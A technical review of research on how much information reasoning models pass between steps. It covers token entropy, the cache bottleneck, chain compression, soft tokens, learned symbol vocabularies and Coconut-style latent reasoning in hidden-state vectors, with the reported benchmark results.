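Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B solve problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions and measured the entropy at over a million tokens. It was below 0.01 for just over half the tokens and above 0.672 for a fifth. Four fifths of the tokens therefore carried less than one bit each, whether the logarithm is natural or base 2. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) likewise found that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed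 almost nothing to the total entropy. If the top fifth averaged two bits, a chain of 1,000 tokens would carry at most about 700 bits, compared with a ceiling of 16,600.

The high-entropy tokens were mostly words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which set the direction of the reasoning that follows. Word endings, pieces of code and parts of mathematical expressions had the lowest entropy.

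But a token with low entropy can still be essential. When a model follows the table from row 17, the token "402" has an entropy near zero, because the model can read the entry in the prompt. Entropy measures how uncertain the token is after the forward pass that produces it. The first layer of the next pass gets the result of that pass only through the token, so it couldn't start from row 402 without it. Low entropy therefore shows that models use little of the token's capacity for new choices, but later steps may still depend on the tokens.

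### What survives in the cache

Comparing one token with one hidden state leaves out the KV cache. In a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ordinary attention, each token would add about 875,000 numbers to the cache, or 14 million bits in a 16-bit format. Later passes can read all of this, so the model keeps more than the token from each step.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, nevertheless call the tokens the only carrier of state between steps. They compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word each time. In their view the cache doesn't change this, because the model could recompute everything in it from the tokens. It could, but it could also look up "402" again in the prompt. The cache holds the results of finished computation, which can be useful even if they add no new information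 in the strict sense.

Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested how much this finished work matters. They deleted parts of the chains of thought of six open models and asked each model for an answer based on what was left. In one condition, the model processed the shortened text from scratch. In the other, the remaining tokens kept their hidden states from the full chain at every layer.

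On AIME 2025, models kept more than 90% of their original accuracy with only the lowest-entropy 20–30% of the tokens if the researchers restored the hidden states. Without the hidden states, the models needed 50–70% of the tokens to do as well. The words were the same in both conditions, so the hidden states must have carried content from the deleted text. Restoring them helped only at some tokens, mainly numbers, and made the results worse at line breaks or sentence endings.

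### What the first layer cannot read

The limit of the cache is that its states are "depth-frozen", as Wang, Cai and colleagues put it. They write the set of earlier states that layer l can read at position t as

reachable(t, l) = all (t′, l′) with t′ < t and l′ < l

Here (t′, l′) is the hidden state at position t′ after layer l′, and layer 0 is the embedding. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Recurrent Transformer*, describe the same limit as layer l reading the cache entries of layer l. The two descriptions agree because the model computes those entries from layer l's input, which is the state after layer l − 1.

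Suppose a model has three layers, each of which can do one lookup, and has to follow a table in which row 17 gives 402, row 402 gives 88 and row 88 gives 731. The hidden states at the position of the token "17" then contain the following:

| State at the first position | Contains | Layers that can read it at the next position |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 17 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| After layer 1 | 402 | 2 and 3 |
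| After layer 2 | 88 | 3 |
| After layer 3 | 731 | none |

If the model writes "731", the number enters layer 1 at the next position, and the model can do three more lookups. If it writes "so" instead, layer 3 at the next position can still copy the 88, but no layer is left to look up row 88. No layer at a later position can read the 731, because the top layer's output is used only to choose the next token and never enters the cache. The model therefore can't get past 731 by writing "so" repeatedly.

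In *information flow in transformers*, the blogger nostalgebraist explains the pattern as a trade-off. Early layers have most of the model ahead of them but read states that have had little processing, while late layers read highly processed states but have few layers left to use them. The restriction exists to allow parallel training. Wang, Cai and colleagues point out that it saves nothing during generation, because the earlier position has already been through all its layers. Their design removes it by feeding the top hidden state back in with the token.

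### Narrow steps, but many of them

The bottleneck limits how much information each step can pass to the first layer of the next, but not how many steps the model can take in a row. Wang, Cai and colleagues note that their wider channel leaves the serial depth of generation essentially unchanged. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure serial depth by counting the operations between written steps, regardless of how many bits each step carries.

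The first layer can attend to every token so far, not just the latest one, so the information available to it can grow by up to 16.6 bits per step. After about 4,000 tokens, the limit equals the number of bits used to store one hidden state.

Many problems need far less than that. A running result in the permutation task is one of 120 arrangements, which takes about 7 bits. A computer program with 50 variables of 20 digits each has a state of about 3,300 bits, which takes at least 200 tokens to write out. But if each instruction changes only one variable, the model can write that variable's name and new value in about five tokens and find the other values earlier in the text. The proofs that transformers can simulate ordinary algorithms rely on this kind of record.

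The bottleneck is most limiting when the whole state changes at every step. Suppose each cell in a row of 1,000 is black or white, and its next colour depends on its neighbours. An irregular row takes 1,000 bits to record, which is at least 61 tokens, although one hidden state would have room for 65 such rows. The model may be able to compute several updates in one pass, but to continue beyond the last layer it has to write out the entire row.

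### Whether a wider channel would carry anything useful

Those 65,536 bits are storage, and a model may not be able to use much of it. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, count only the bits that survive noise and imprecision. The most that can pass through N written tokens, or through T steps that each consist of g vectors, is

tokens: N × log₂(vocabulary size)

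vectors: T × g × d × B

where d is the number of dimensions and B the number of reliable bits in each. With 4,096 dimensions, a vector already matches a token when B is 0.004. If B is 0.1, the vector can carry about 410 bits, as much as 25 tokens.

So a vector has more capacity under almost any assumption, but the model still has to learn to put useful information in it. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to reason in vectors on school-level word problems. When the training signal came only from the final answer, reasoning in vectors was no better than answering directly. The bound also allows the vectors to contain noise or accidental correlations.

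*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* considers whether the lost information matters. Tokens may capture the distinctions between hidden states that people care about, making the rest superfluous. A narrow input might also help the early layers specialise, because they wouldn't have to handle everything that had accumulated in the top layers at the previous position. The essay's counterargument, paraphrased from Eric Drexler, is that it would be strange if the best language for machines that can use vectors consisted of tokens for the sounds of human speech.

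Both sides seem partly right, depending on the problem. One token is enough when the next step needs only a row number, but not when it needs the contents of 1,000 cells.

Choosing a definite token can also protect a computation from small errors, as Nye and colleagues hoped in 2021. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026) prove a version of this in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*. If errors in the scores are never large enough to change which token scores highest at each step, a model that always takes the highest-scoring token writes the same chain as it would without the errors, however long the chain is.

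A model that passes on vectors also passes on their errors. If each step multiplies the existing error by a factor L and adds fresh noise, the expected squared error after M steps is

(1 − L^(2M)) / (1 − L²) × squared error from one step

For L = 1.1, this is 27 times the error of a single step after 10 steps, and about 66,000 times after 50. For L = 0.9, it levels off at about five times the error of a single step. Zou and colleagues treat the accumulation of errors as a basic weakness of reasoning in vectors, but by their formula it is serious only if the steps don't shrink errors. If L is the largest factor by which a step can stretch an error, the formula also gives only the worst case.

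The guarantee for tokens follows almost directly from the assumption that errors are too small to change which token is chosen. When an error is slightly larger, rounding turns a small inaccuracy into a definite mistake, such as 403 instead of 402. Sampling can produce the same mistake even when the scores are exact, because it sometimes picks the second most likely token.

As evidence, Zou and colleagues cite results for Coconut, which replaces written steps with vectors. Coconut scored 34.1% on GSM8K, compared with 42.9% for a written chain. This fits the theory, but Coconut also averaged 8 tokens per problem while the written chains averaged 25, so part of the difference may come from having fewer steps.

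Choosing one token also discards the alternatives. If a model gives one approach a 55% probability and another 45%, only the chosen one reaches the first layer in the next pass. A vector can represent both. On ProsQA, a logic test that rewards exploring several routes, Coconut, which passes a vector between steps, scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for written steps and 76.7% for direct answers.

That is a large loss, though a model can recover some of it by going back and writing out the other route. Users can also run several chains. Random choice even seems to help at the points where the reasoning branches. Qwen3-8B did better on AIME when Wang, Yu and colleagues moderately raised the temperature only at high-entropy tokens, and worse when they lowered it there.

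### How far a chain can shrink

If many tokens contribute little, it should be possible to remove them. To find out which steps matter, Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2025) measure the information gain of each step, roughly how much it adds to what the chain reveals about the correct answer (*Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs Through Information Theory*). In tests that included arithmetic and GSM8K, this measure located reasoning failures more accurately than methods that look only at the outcome.

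*Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) found that information about the answer peaks at a few tokens, mostly words such as "Hmm" and "Wait". Preventing a model from writing these words lowered its scores, while suppressing other tokens had little effect.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, used entropy to decide what to cut. They proved that

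information a step adds about the answer, given all the other steps ≤ entropy of the step

and concluded that low-entropy steps are likely to be redundant. They took finished chains, replaced the 80% of steps with the lowest entropy by a marker for a skipped step, and had the model answer from what remained. Two of the models were small ones trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | MATH-500, full → cut | Tokens saved | AIME 2024, full → cut | Tokens saved |
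|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 88.2% → 88.2% | 30% | 63.3% → 56.7% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 84.4% → 82.2% | 31% | 65.5% → 58.6% | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% → 91.1% | 27% | 79.3% → 81.5% | 45% |

The token savings are much smaller than 80% because the deleted steps were short. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each drop of about seven points is two problems.

Entropy may not be why this works. Li, Zhong and colleagues found that deleting steps at random did much more damage, but they compared the two on 50 problems. Candussio and colleagues repeated the comparison with six models on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions, and choosing sentences by entropy was never significantly better than choosing at random. When they removed half or more of the chain for gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, keeping random sentences preserved 78–90% of the original accuracy, keeping high-entropy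 sentences preserved 60–89%, and keeping low-entropy ones preserved 40–79%. Their test deserves more weight because it is broader, and it suggests that the useful content is spread across the chain.

One problem with entropy is that it mixes different choices. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) separates connectives and formatting, which it calls scaffolding, from content. If s is the probability that the next token is scaffolding, the entropy splits into

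H = H(scaffolding or content) + s × H(which scaffolding) + (1 − s) × H(which content)

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of writing the total next, always as 12, and a 50% chance of writing one of four equally likely connectives. The entropy is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 bits, which comes from whether the model writes the total or a connective and which connective it writes, not from uncertainty about the total. Candussio and colleagues found that keeping low-entropy tokens had seemed to work in mathematics because the numbers that carry the content there often have low entropy.

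Deleting steps from a finished chain shows only that the remaining steps are enough to give the answer. The model may have needed the deleted steps to write the ones that remain, and by the end the chain may contain the answer several times. A better test is to train a model to write less. Li, Zhong and colleagues did this by rewarding correct answers and skipped steps, and their models used 35–57% fewer tokens without losing accuracy.

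Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, instead penalized the model for each token it wrote, with a larger penalty for tokens to which a separate language model assigned low probability. With a mild penalty, a model of 1.5 billion parameters wrote chains about 24% shorter, and its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 1.5 points. Small models therefore seem able to do without roughly a quarter to a half of the tokens they write, a much smaller reduction than the several-thousand-fold gap between a token and a hidden state would suggest.

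Massoli and colleagues base their method on the information bottleneck principle, which is a different idea from the token bottleneck despite the name. The principle describes a goal for learning. Given an input X and a target Y, the learner looks for a representation Z that minimises

I(X; Z) − μ × I(Y; Z)

where I is the information that two things share and μ sets the balance between them. The representation should drop whatever doesn't help to predict the target, so losing information is part of the aim. The token bottleneck is a fixed feature of how language models generate text, and it can cut off results that the model still needs.

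The original principle also assumes that Z is the only route from the input to the prediction. A language model can still attend to the prompt while it writes the answer, so Massoli and colleagues replace the second term with I(Y; Z | X), which measures only the information about the answer that the chain adds to the prompt. If all 100,000 tokens are equally likely, each one carries log₂(100,000) bits, which is the 16.6-bit ceiling. In that special case, a penalty on information is equivalent to a penalty on length.

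## Making each step carry more: token mixtures and learned vocabularies

If most tokens in a chain of thought carry less than one bit, passing on more information at each step might let a model use fewer steps. The simplest way to pass on more is to feed back an average of the candidates for the next token instead of choosing one.

### Averaging the candidates

Researchers call this average a soft token. It is

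next input = sum over all tokens k of p(k) × e(k)

where p(k) is the probability of token k and e(k) is its embedding. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, (2, 1) for "add" and (0, 3) for "subtract". If the model gives "add" 60% and "subtract" 40%, the next input is 0.6 × (2, 1) + 0.4 × (0, 3) = (1.2, 1.8).

This vector preserves both options and their weights, whereas sampling would pass on only one word. A real model's vocabulary has far more tokens than an embedding has numbers, so different mixtures can have the same average. But programs usually keep only the most likely tokens, perhaps 10 or 15, and then the average normally determines the mixture in principle.

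The links between successive choices are harder to preserve. Suppose "add" goes with 5 and "subtract" with 7. The next soft token is a 60–40 average of 5 and 7, and the two vectors don't show which number belongs to which operation. When the model is almost certain of the next token, the soft token is nearly the same as the ordinary one, so using it adds little.

In *Soft Thinking*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) tried this on three models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, without further training. The models reasoned in soft tokens and then wrote the answer in ordinary ones. On four mathematics and science tests, average accuracy rose by 1.1 to 2.5 points, and correct solutions took 12% to 22% fewer tokens. On three coding tests, accuracy rose by less than a point.

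The models had not been trained on such inputs and tended to repeat themselves. Zhang, He and colleagues therefore ended the reasoning once a model's confidence had stayed high for a set number of steps in a row. Without this rule, QwQ-32B scored 73.3% on AIME 2024, below the 76.9% it got with ordinary sampling. With the rule and the best of the settings they tried, it scored 83.3%. Ordinary greedy decoding without the rule scored 80.0%, only one problem fewer out of 30.

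### Whether models use the mixture

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) got worse results in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*. They let each model reason until the end marker became the most likely token. The table shows average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and coding.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Sampling | Soft tokens | Soft tokens with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.6% | 78.5% | 72.1% | 79.6% |
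| QwQ-32B | 82.6% | 82.4% | 80.1% | 83.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.9% | 83.0% | 79.2% | 83.4% |

To find out why, they examined nearly a million reasoning steps by QwQ-32B. At each step, they compared the model's prediction after the soft token with its predictions after the most likely token alone and after the second most likely token alone. The prediction after the soft token was nearly identical to the one after the most likely token, and often had almost nothing in common with the one after the second most likely token.

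They also built soft tokens by mixing two tokens that led to different continuations, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Using the logit lens, which reads words from hidden states, they found traces of both continuations in the first two or three layers. In later layers, the first continuation dominated and the second faded.

Soft tokens therefore work much like greedy decoding in these models. This explains the DeepSeek model's low score, since that model also did badly with greedy decoding, but not the low score of QwQ-32B, which did slightly better with greedy decoding than with sampling. Unfamiliar inputs may have caused part of QwQ-32B's drop in score.

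The last column of the table shows what happened when Wu and colleagues added randomness. They drew a random number g(k) from a Gumbel distribution for each token and used the weights

weight(k) = softmax over k of ((log p(k) + g(k)) / τ)

With τ near zero, this is ordinary sampling. At 0.5, the value they used, several tokens usually keep some weight. In the example above, "subtract" would get the larger weight 40% of the time, as often as sampling would choose it. The gain over sampling was only 0.4 to 1.1 points, so most of the improvement over plain soft tokens came from restoring randomness.

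### Why reinforcement learning needs randomness

Reinforcement learning compares different attempts at the same problem. If a model feeds back the exact average at every step, the same prompt always produces the same chain. Only the final answer can vary, so training has no alternative chains to compare.

In *TARPO*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much variety this removes. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with ordinary reinforcement learning and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. With ordinary tokens, a single attempt was correct 53.1% of the time, and at least one of 32 attempts was correct for 81.7% of problems. With soft tokens at every step, the figures were 53.2% and 54.1%, so the extra attempts hardly helped.

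Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, solved this by adding random noise to each soft token, about a third as large as a typical embedding. For noise of size σ, the log probability of a noisy vector is

− (distance from the soft token without noise)² / 2σ² + constant

Training can now treat the noisy vector as a choice. If an attempt succeeds, training adjusts the model so that its soft tokens move closer to the noisy vectors used in that attempt. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) uses Gumbel noise instead, which keeps every input a weighted average of token embeddings.

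Butt and colleagues used soft tokens to train three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. In a single attempt, these models did about as well as models trained on ordinary tokens. With 32 attempts they did better on average, because their attempts were more varied. They did best when they wrote ordinary tokens after training, which suggests that soft tokens helped by encouraging exploration during training, not by carrying more information. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) likewise uses mixtures mainly during training.

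*Multiplex Thinking* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps ordinary sampling but draws several tokens at each step and averages their embeddings. The probability of the combination is the product of the tokens' probabilities, so reinforcement learning works as usual. If one token has all the probability, every draw is the same and the average is that token's ordinary embedding.

They tested a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters on six mathematics benchmarks. By my calculation from their results, the average score was 35.8% for ordinary chains, 37.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 41.6% with their method. But soft tokens with Gumbel noise reached 40.3% without any training. The tests stopped every response at 4,096 tokens, which is too few for many of this model's chains. The averaged tokens made responses shorter, so some of the gain may come from more responses reaching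 an answer before the limit.

In TARPO, the model learns to choose between an ordinary and a soft token at each step. The soft tokens are deterministic, but the choice and the ordinary tokens are sampled. Averaged over three Qwen models, TARPO scored 0.5 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning with one attempt and 1.2 points higher with 32. No model in the study had more than 8 billion parameters.

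### One vector for a written step

A soft token mixes alternative tokens for one position. *MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a model to make each vector stand for several tokens in a row, such as a whole line of arithmetic.

To do this, they turn each step of a written solution into a list of weights over the vocabulary. They give the first token weight 1, the second 0.9, the third 0.81 and so on, then scale the weights to add up to one. For "60 / 2 = 30", the five tokens get 0.244, 0.220, 0.198, 0.178 and 0.160. The falling weights preserve the order of the tokens, whereas equal weights would give "30 / 2 = 60" the same list. If a token appears twice, its weights are added together. Suleymanzade and colleagues proved that, for a step of known length, each total can come from only one set of positions, so the list determines the step exactly.

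The model produces one vector per step, and the matrix that normally scores the next token turns it into a predicted list. Training reduces the difference

sum over k of target(k) × log(target(k) / predicted(k))

and also rewards a correct final answer. The vector fed back to the first layer is the hidden state itself, so the list serves only as a training target. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after training on solutions written as short equations.

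| Model | Direct answer | Six MUX vectors | Written equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.1% | 48.1% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30.9% | 56.7% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.3% | 65.0% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 68.1% | 71.7% |

Six vectors replaced about 14 written tokens, or about 35 when the solutions were in ordinary sentences. The method beat written steps in 15 of 32 comparisons, many of them on problems unlike the training data. Recovering the exact order mattered less than the theory might suggest, probably because the order of a short equation is often easy to guess. In a test with Llama 3.2 1B, falling weights gave 57.2% and equal weights gave 54.2%.

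The vectors had a clearer advantage on search problems. In one task, the model puts a plus or minus sign before each number in a list to get the smallest total that isn't negative. If the list starts with 3 and 1, the possible totals so far are 4, 2, −2 and −4, and the training target for the second vector contains all four. MUX solved 99.6% of these problems, compared with 84.6% for written steps. So a model can learn to follow several possibilities at once. The models tested by Wu and colleagues mostly followed one, but they had trained only on ordinary tokens.

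### New symbols for reasoning

A model can also keep choosing one token at a time but use a vocabulary made for reasoning. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 new, meaningless tokens to the vocabularies of three small models. Their method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, lets a model write a sequence of up to 128 of these tokens before its answer.

The model first trains on sequences containing a question, a written solution, random new tokens and the answer. The new tokens can attend to the written solution, but the answer can't, so anything useful in the solution has to reach the answer through the hidden states at the new tokens. The model then trains without the written solution and chooses the new tokens itself. Three rounds of both kinds of training follow, with tokens chosen by the model in place of the random ones. Finally, reinforcement learning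 rewards sequences that lead to good answers. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, with the average number of tokens, including the answer, in brackets.

| Test | Trained without written reasoning | Trained to write reasoning | Abstract tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 85.8% (394) | 92.6% (1,671) | 90.8% (144) |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 39.4% (499) | 51.5% (1,382) | 50.5% (174) |
| AIME 2025 | 18.9% (2,745) | 25.6% (9,343) | 24.4% (3,438) |

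On MATH-500, the abstract tokens cut the total length by a factor of 11.6 and lowered the score by 1.8 points. On AIME 2025, at most 128 of the 3,438 tokens could be abstract, so the model apparently still did much of its reasoning in words. The model in the first column also had no reinforcement learning, so the abstract tokens may not account for all of the difference.

The new tokens do more than filler, however. Shuffling them lowered the MATH-500 score by 7.8 points, and a model given identical pause tokens scored only 78.6%. The model probably saves tokens by leaving out grammar and explanation, and by storing intermediate results in the hidden states at the new tokens, which it can then use to produce the answer. The saving can't come from more information in each token, because a choice among 64 tokens conveys at most 6 bits, compared with 16.6 for an ordinary token.

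In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a vocabulary of about 10,000 symbols from written reasoning. Their method, Discrete Latent Reasoning, renders a written solution as an image, and a network made for reading documents compresses the image into a short series of vectors. The method then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in the learned vocabulary. Training a decoder to reconstruct the text from these entries helps the vocabulary preserve the solution's meaning.

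The language model first learns how the symbols relate to text, and then learns to write them between a question and its answer. Both stages can use teacher forcing, as with ordinary text. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, and also rewards symbol sequences whose decoded text lets another model find the answer.

With Qwen3-4B, this gave 62.2% on GSM8K using an average of 6.5 symbols, compared with 83.1% for written steps of about 120 tokens and 27.4% for direct answers. On MATH-500, a model with 8 billion parameters got 54.0% with about 30 symbols, 69.4% with 311 written tokens and 33.5% when answering directly. The symbols kept roughly 60% of the gain from written steps while using a tenth of the tokens or fewer. Larger vocabularies of up to 40,000 symbols brought no further improvement.

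### Several words at a time

The forum post *Use more text than one token to avoid neuralese* proposes passing more information between steps while keeping it in ordinary language. After each forward pass, a small decoder would turn the final hidden state into several words, and an encoder would combine them into the next input. Four tokens could carry up to 66 bits. A commenter worried that groups of tokens chosen independently would not form readable text. The reply was that the decoder would write the words in order, each depending on the previous ones. The post reports no experiments of its own, but its author links two papers that already use such decoders.

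The table compares these proposals with ordinary tokens.

| Method | Most information per step | Training | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary token | 16.6 bits | standard | ordinary text |
| Soft token | far more in principle, but models mostly use the likeliest token | none, or reinforcement learning with noise | likeliest tokens form readable text |
| Multiplex Thinking | 16.6 bits per sampled token | reinforcement learning | list of sampled tokens |
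| MUX | about 180 bits in the longest training targets | written solutions divided into steps | approximate list of tokens |
| Abstract Chain-of-Thought | 6 bits | written solutions, then reinforcement learning | no known meaning |
| Discrete Latent Reasoning | 13.3 bits | image-based vocabulary, then three stages | text from a decoder, with errors |
| Several text tokens | 16.6 bits per token | same objective as for ordinary tokens, with an added decoder | ordinary text |

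The decoder in Discrete Latent Reasoning can get details wrong when it translates the symbols into text. For a problem about a runner, it recovered the right multiplications but wrote "miles" instead of "metres". In another problem, it changed the name Eliza to Ethan and added a meaningless phrase about "comic pays". Chang and colleagues consider such errors harmless because the arithmetic was right. But the decoder learned to produce plausible solutions, so a reader can't be sure which details came from the symbols.

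More capacity per step has not reliably improved reasoning. Soft tokens have far more capacity than ordinary ones, yet without noise their average gain over ordinary sampling was at most 2.5 points in one study, and they did worse than sampling in another. With Gumbel noise, the average gains ranged from 0.4 to 4.5 points. Abstract tokens have less capacity than ordinary ones and still came close to the accuracy of much longer written chains. One commenter on the forum post doubted that the bottleneck limits current models at all. The commenter argued that reinforcement learning could easily push models towards denser text, yet their chains remain repetitive and easy to predict.

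## Replacing words with hidden states

MUX feeds a hidden state back to the first layer, but trains it to stand for particular words. Coconut, an earlier method, has no such training target. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024).

### Coconut, stage by stage

A marker after the question switches the model into latent mode. From then on, each pass takes the previous position's final hidden state as its input, and the model chooses no token. After a fixed number of passes, a second marker switches the model back, and it writes the answer as ordinary text. Hao and colleagues also trained a classifier to decide when to stop, and this worked about as well as using a fixed number of passes.

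In the earlier example of a three-layer model following a table, Coconut would pass the 731 from the top layer directly back to the first, without writing a token. Each vector passed back this way therefore adds as much serial depth as a written token.

It is hard to teach the model what to put in the vectors, because no dataset contains correct hidden states. Hao and colleagues adapted a curriculum from Deng and colleagues (2024). The model first trains on complete written solutions. In the next stage, vectors replace the first written step, and the model learns to write the remaining steps and the answer. Each later stage replaces one more step. For GSM8K, they used two vectors per step and three of these replacement stages, for a total of six vectors. A last stage then removed any remaining written steps without adding vectors.

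Training penalizes the model only on the remaining text, so a vector doesn't have to reproduce the step it replaced, as long as it helps the model write what follows. Training can also trace an error in the answer back through all the vectors, which it can't do through sampled tokens.

All the original experiments used GPT-2. ProntoQA and ProsQA are logic tests that use statements about invented categories, such as "every yumpus is a rempus", and ProsQA has more lines of inference that don't lead to the answer.

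| Version | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Direct answer | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the curriculum | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |
| Same curriculum, pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Same curriculum, nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |

Coconut scored lower than written steps on GSM8K, though it still scored ten points higher with its vectors than with pause tokens. It beat written steps on ProsQA, but the same curriculum gave nearly the same score there when the vectors were replaced with pause tokens or with nothing at all. Hao and colleagues concluded that computing capacity may not be what limits models on ProsQA and the other logic test. The ProsQA result is therefore weak evidence that a written chain loses much by committing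 to one word at a time.

### Several branches in one vector

Hao and colleagues proposed that a vector can hold several lines of reasoning at once. To examine the vectors, they made the model switch to text early. In one problem, Alex belongs to four categories, and the model has to find which of them leads to the target. After one vector, the model spread its probability over the four, with 33% on the most likely one. After two vectors, it put 87% on a category that it could reach only through one of those four. They compared this to breadth-first search, which follows all branches one step at a time. But any language model spreads its probability when the next word is uncertain, so this result alone doesn't show that the model is searching.

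Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that such a search is possible. The task is graph reachability. The prompt lists one-way links between points, and the model has to say which of two candidates it can reach from a starting point. In their construction, the vector after c steps is

vector(c) = (1 / √|V_c|) × sum of the embeddings of all points in V_c

where V_c is the set of points within c links of the start, and |V_c| is their number. If A links to B and C, the first vector is (A + B + C) / √3.

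Two layers are enough to compute each vector from the previous one. In the first, the token that marks the end of each link copies the link's two endpoints. In the second, the current vector attends to all links that start at points already in the mixture, and adds the points where those links end. The feed-forward network then removes faint traces of other points and gives the remaining points equal weight. At the end, the model compares the two candidates with the mixture and picks the one that the mixture contains.

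With hidden states, the number of steps equals the graph's diameter, which is the number of links on the shortest route between the two points farthest apart. For written chains, the best result Zhu, Hao and colleagues cite is Merrill and Sabharwal's, which takes about n² tokens for a graph of n points. A graph with 1,000 points and a diameter of 10 would therefore take ten vectors, compared with about a million tokens.

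The real gap is probably much smaller, since nobody had proved that written chains need so many tokens. An ordinary search program processes each point and each link once. A later result by Li, Svete and colleagues on imitating such programs implies that a written chain for 1,000 points and 3,000 links would take some tens of thousands of tokens, ignoring constant factors. The construction with vectors also assumes that all token embeddings are at right angles, so the hidden state needs at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has tokens. Real hidden states are far smaller, so the embeddings overlap and a sum of many of them is harder to read.

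Zhu, Hao and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on ProsQA problems with three or four steps. It solved nearly all of them when it reasoned with vectors, and about 75% when it wrote out its steps or answered directly. A 12-layer model that wrote out its steps reached 83%, and guessing gives 50%. But the written chains in training showed only the correct route, so these models never learned to search and backtrack in text.

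In the two-layer model, the first vector gave links from reachable points an average attention score of 2.12 and other links 0.04. For the fourth vector, those averages were 0.29 and 0.12, while links on the correct route averaged 2.23. The search therefore started broad and became selective, although the proof keeps every branch at equal weight. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), a follow-up, analyses how training produces these mixtures.

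### Which problems favour vectors

In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) extend the argument from graphs to any computation that can be drawn as a network of small operations. A written chain can record only one result at a time, so it needs more tokens as the number of operations grows. The number of vectors grows only with the number of levels in the network, because a wide enough vector can hold all the results from one level. A computation with 1,000 operations in ten levels takes about 1,000 tokens or ten vectors.

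They also proved a limit on written chains. TC^k is like TC0, except that the depth of the circuits may grow in proportion to (log n)^k. With calculations to about log n bits,

(log n)^k vectors solve exactly the problems in TC^k

(log n)^k written tokens solve only problems in TC^(k−1)

The second line extends the argument that a circuit can try all chains of log n tokens in parallel, by cutting a longer chain into blocks of log n tokens and replacing each block with a circuit of fixed depth. Vectors have an advantage only if TC^(k−1) and TC^k differ, which is a standard but unproved assumption. The proof also allows the hidden state to grow with the size of the computation and the model to differ for each input length, so it does not show that a vector of 4,096 numbers can replace an arbitrarily long chain.

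Written chains have an advantage over vectors on problems where randomness helps. One example is estimating how many settings of a formula's variables make it true, when the formula is true if any one of a long list of conditions holds. Fast methods exist that draw settings at random and extrapolate, but no fast method without randomness is known. A model that samples its tokens can carry out the random method, whereas Coconut computes the same vectors every time for a given input. Xu and Sato proved that written chains can therefore approximate some counts and probability distributions that deterministically computed vectors cannot, assuming that randomness does help with such problems. Adding noise to the vectors would remove this limit.

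Xu and Sato used transformers that repeat their layers over the whole text in their experiments, because these were easier to train than Coconut. Four repetitions gave 99.4% accuracy on evaluating arithmetic expressions, compared with 82.5% for a written chain of 64 tokens. The 64-token chain did slightly better on counting the edits needed to turn one string into another, with 94.8% accuracy compared with 90.7% for eight repetitions. Each repetition takes much more computation than one token because it processes every position again. Xu and Sato argue that a repetition and a token still take about the same time, because graphics processors handle the extra work in parallel.

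### Whether trained models use their vectors

The pause-token results suggested that Coconut's vectors did little on logic tests. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) tested this directly by replacing the vectors with an average vector. Accuracy on ProsQA and ProntoQA didn't change for either GPT-2 or Llama 3.2 1B. On arithmetic word problems, GPT-2's accuracy fell by 26.0 points and Llama's by 5.8, so the vectors did carry information that the models used on those problems.

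*The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) tested pretrained models fine-tuned with Coconut's method on a task meant to require parallel search, and found that latent thinking contributed at most 1.0%. The right answer dominated from the first vector to the last, apparently because the models had learned to find it in a single forward pass and then copy it along. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found that disturbing the vectors had little effect, and attributed this to similar shortcuts.

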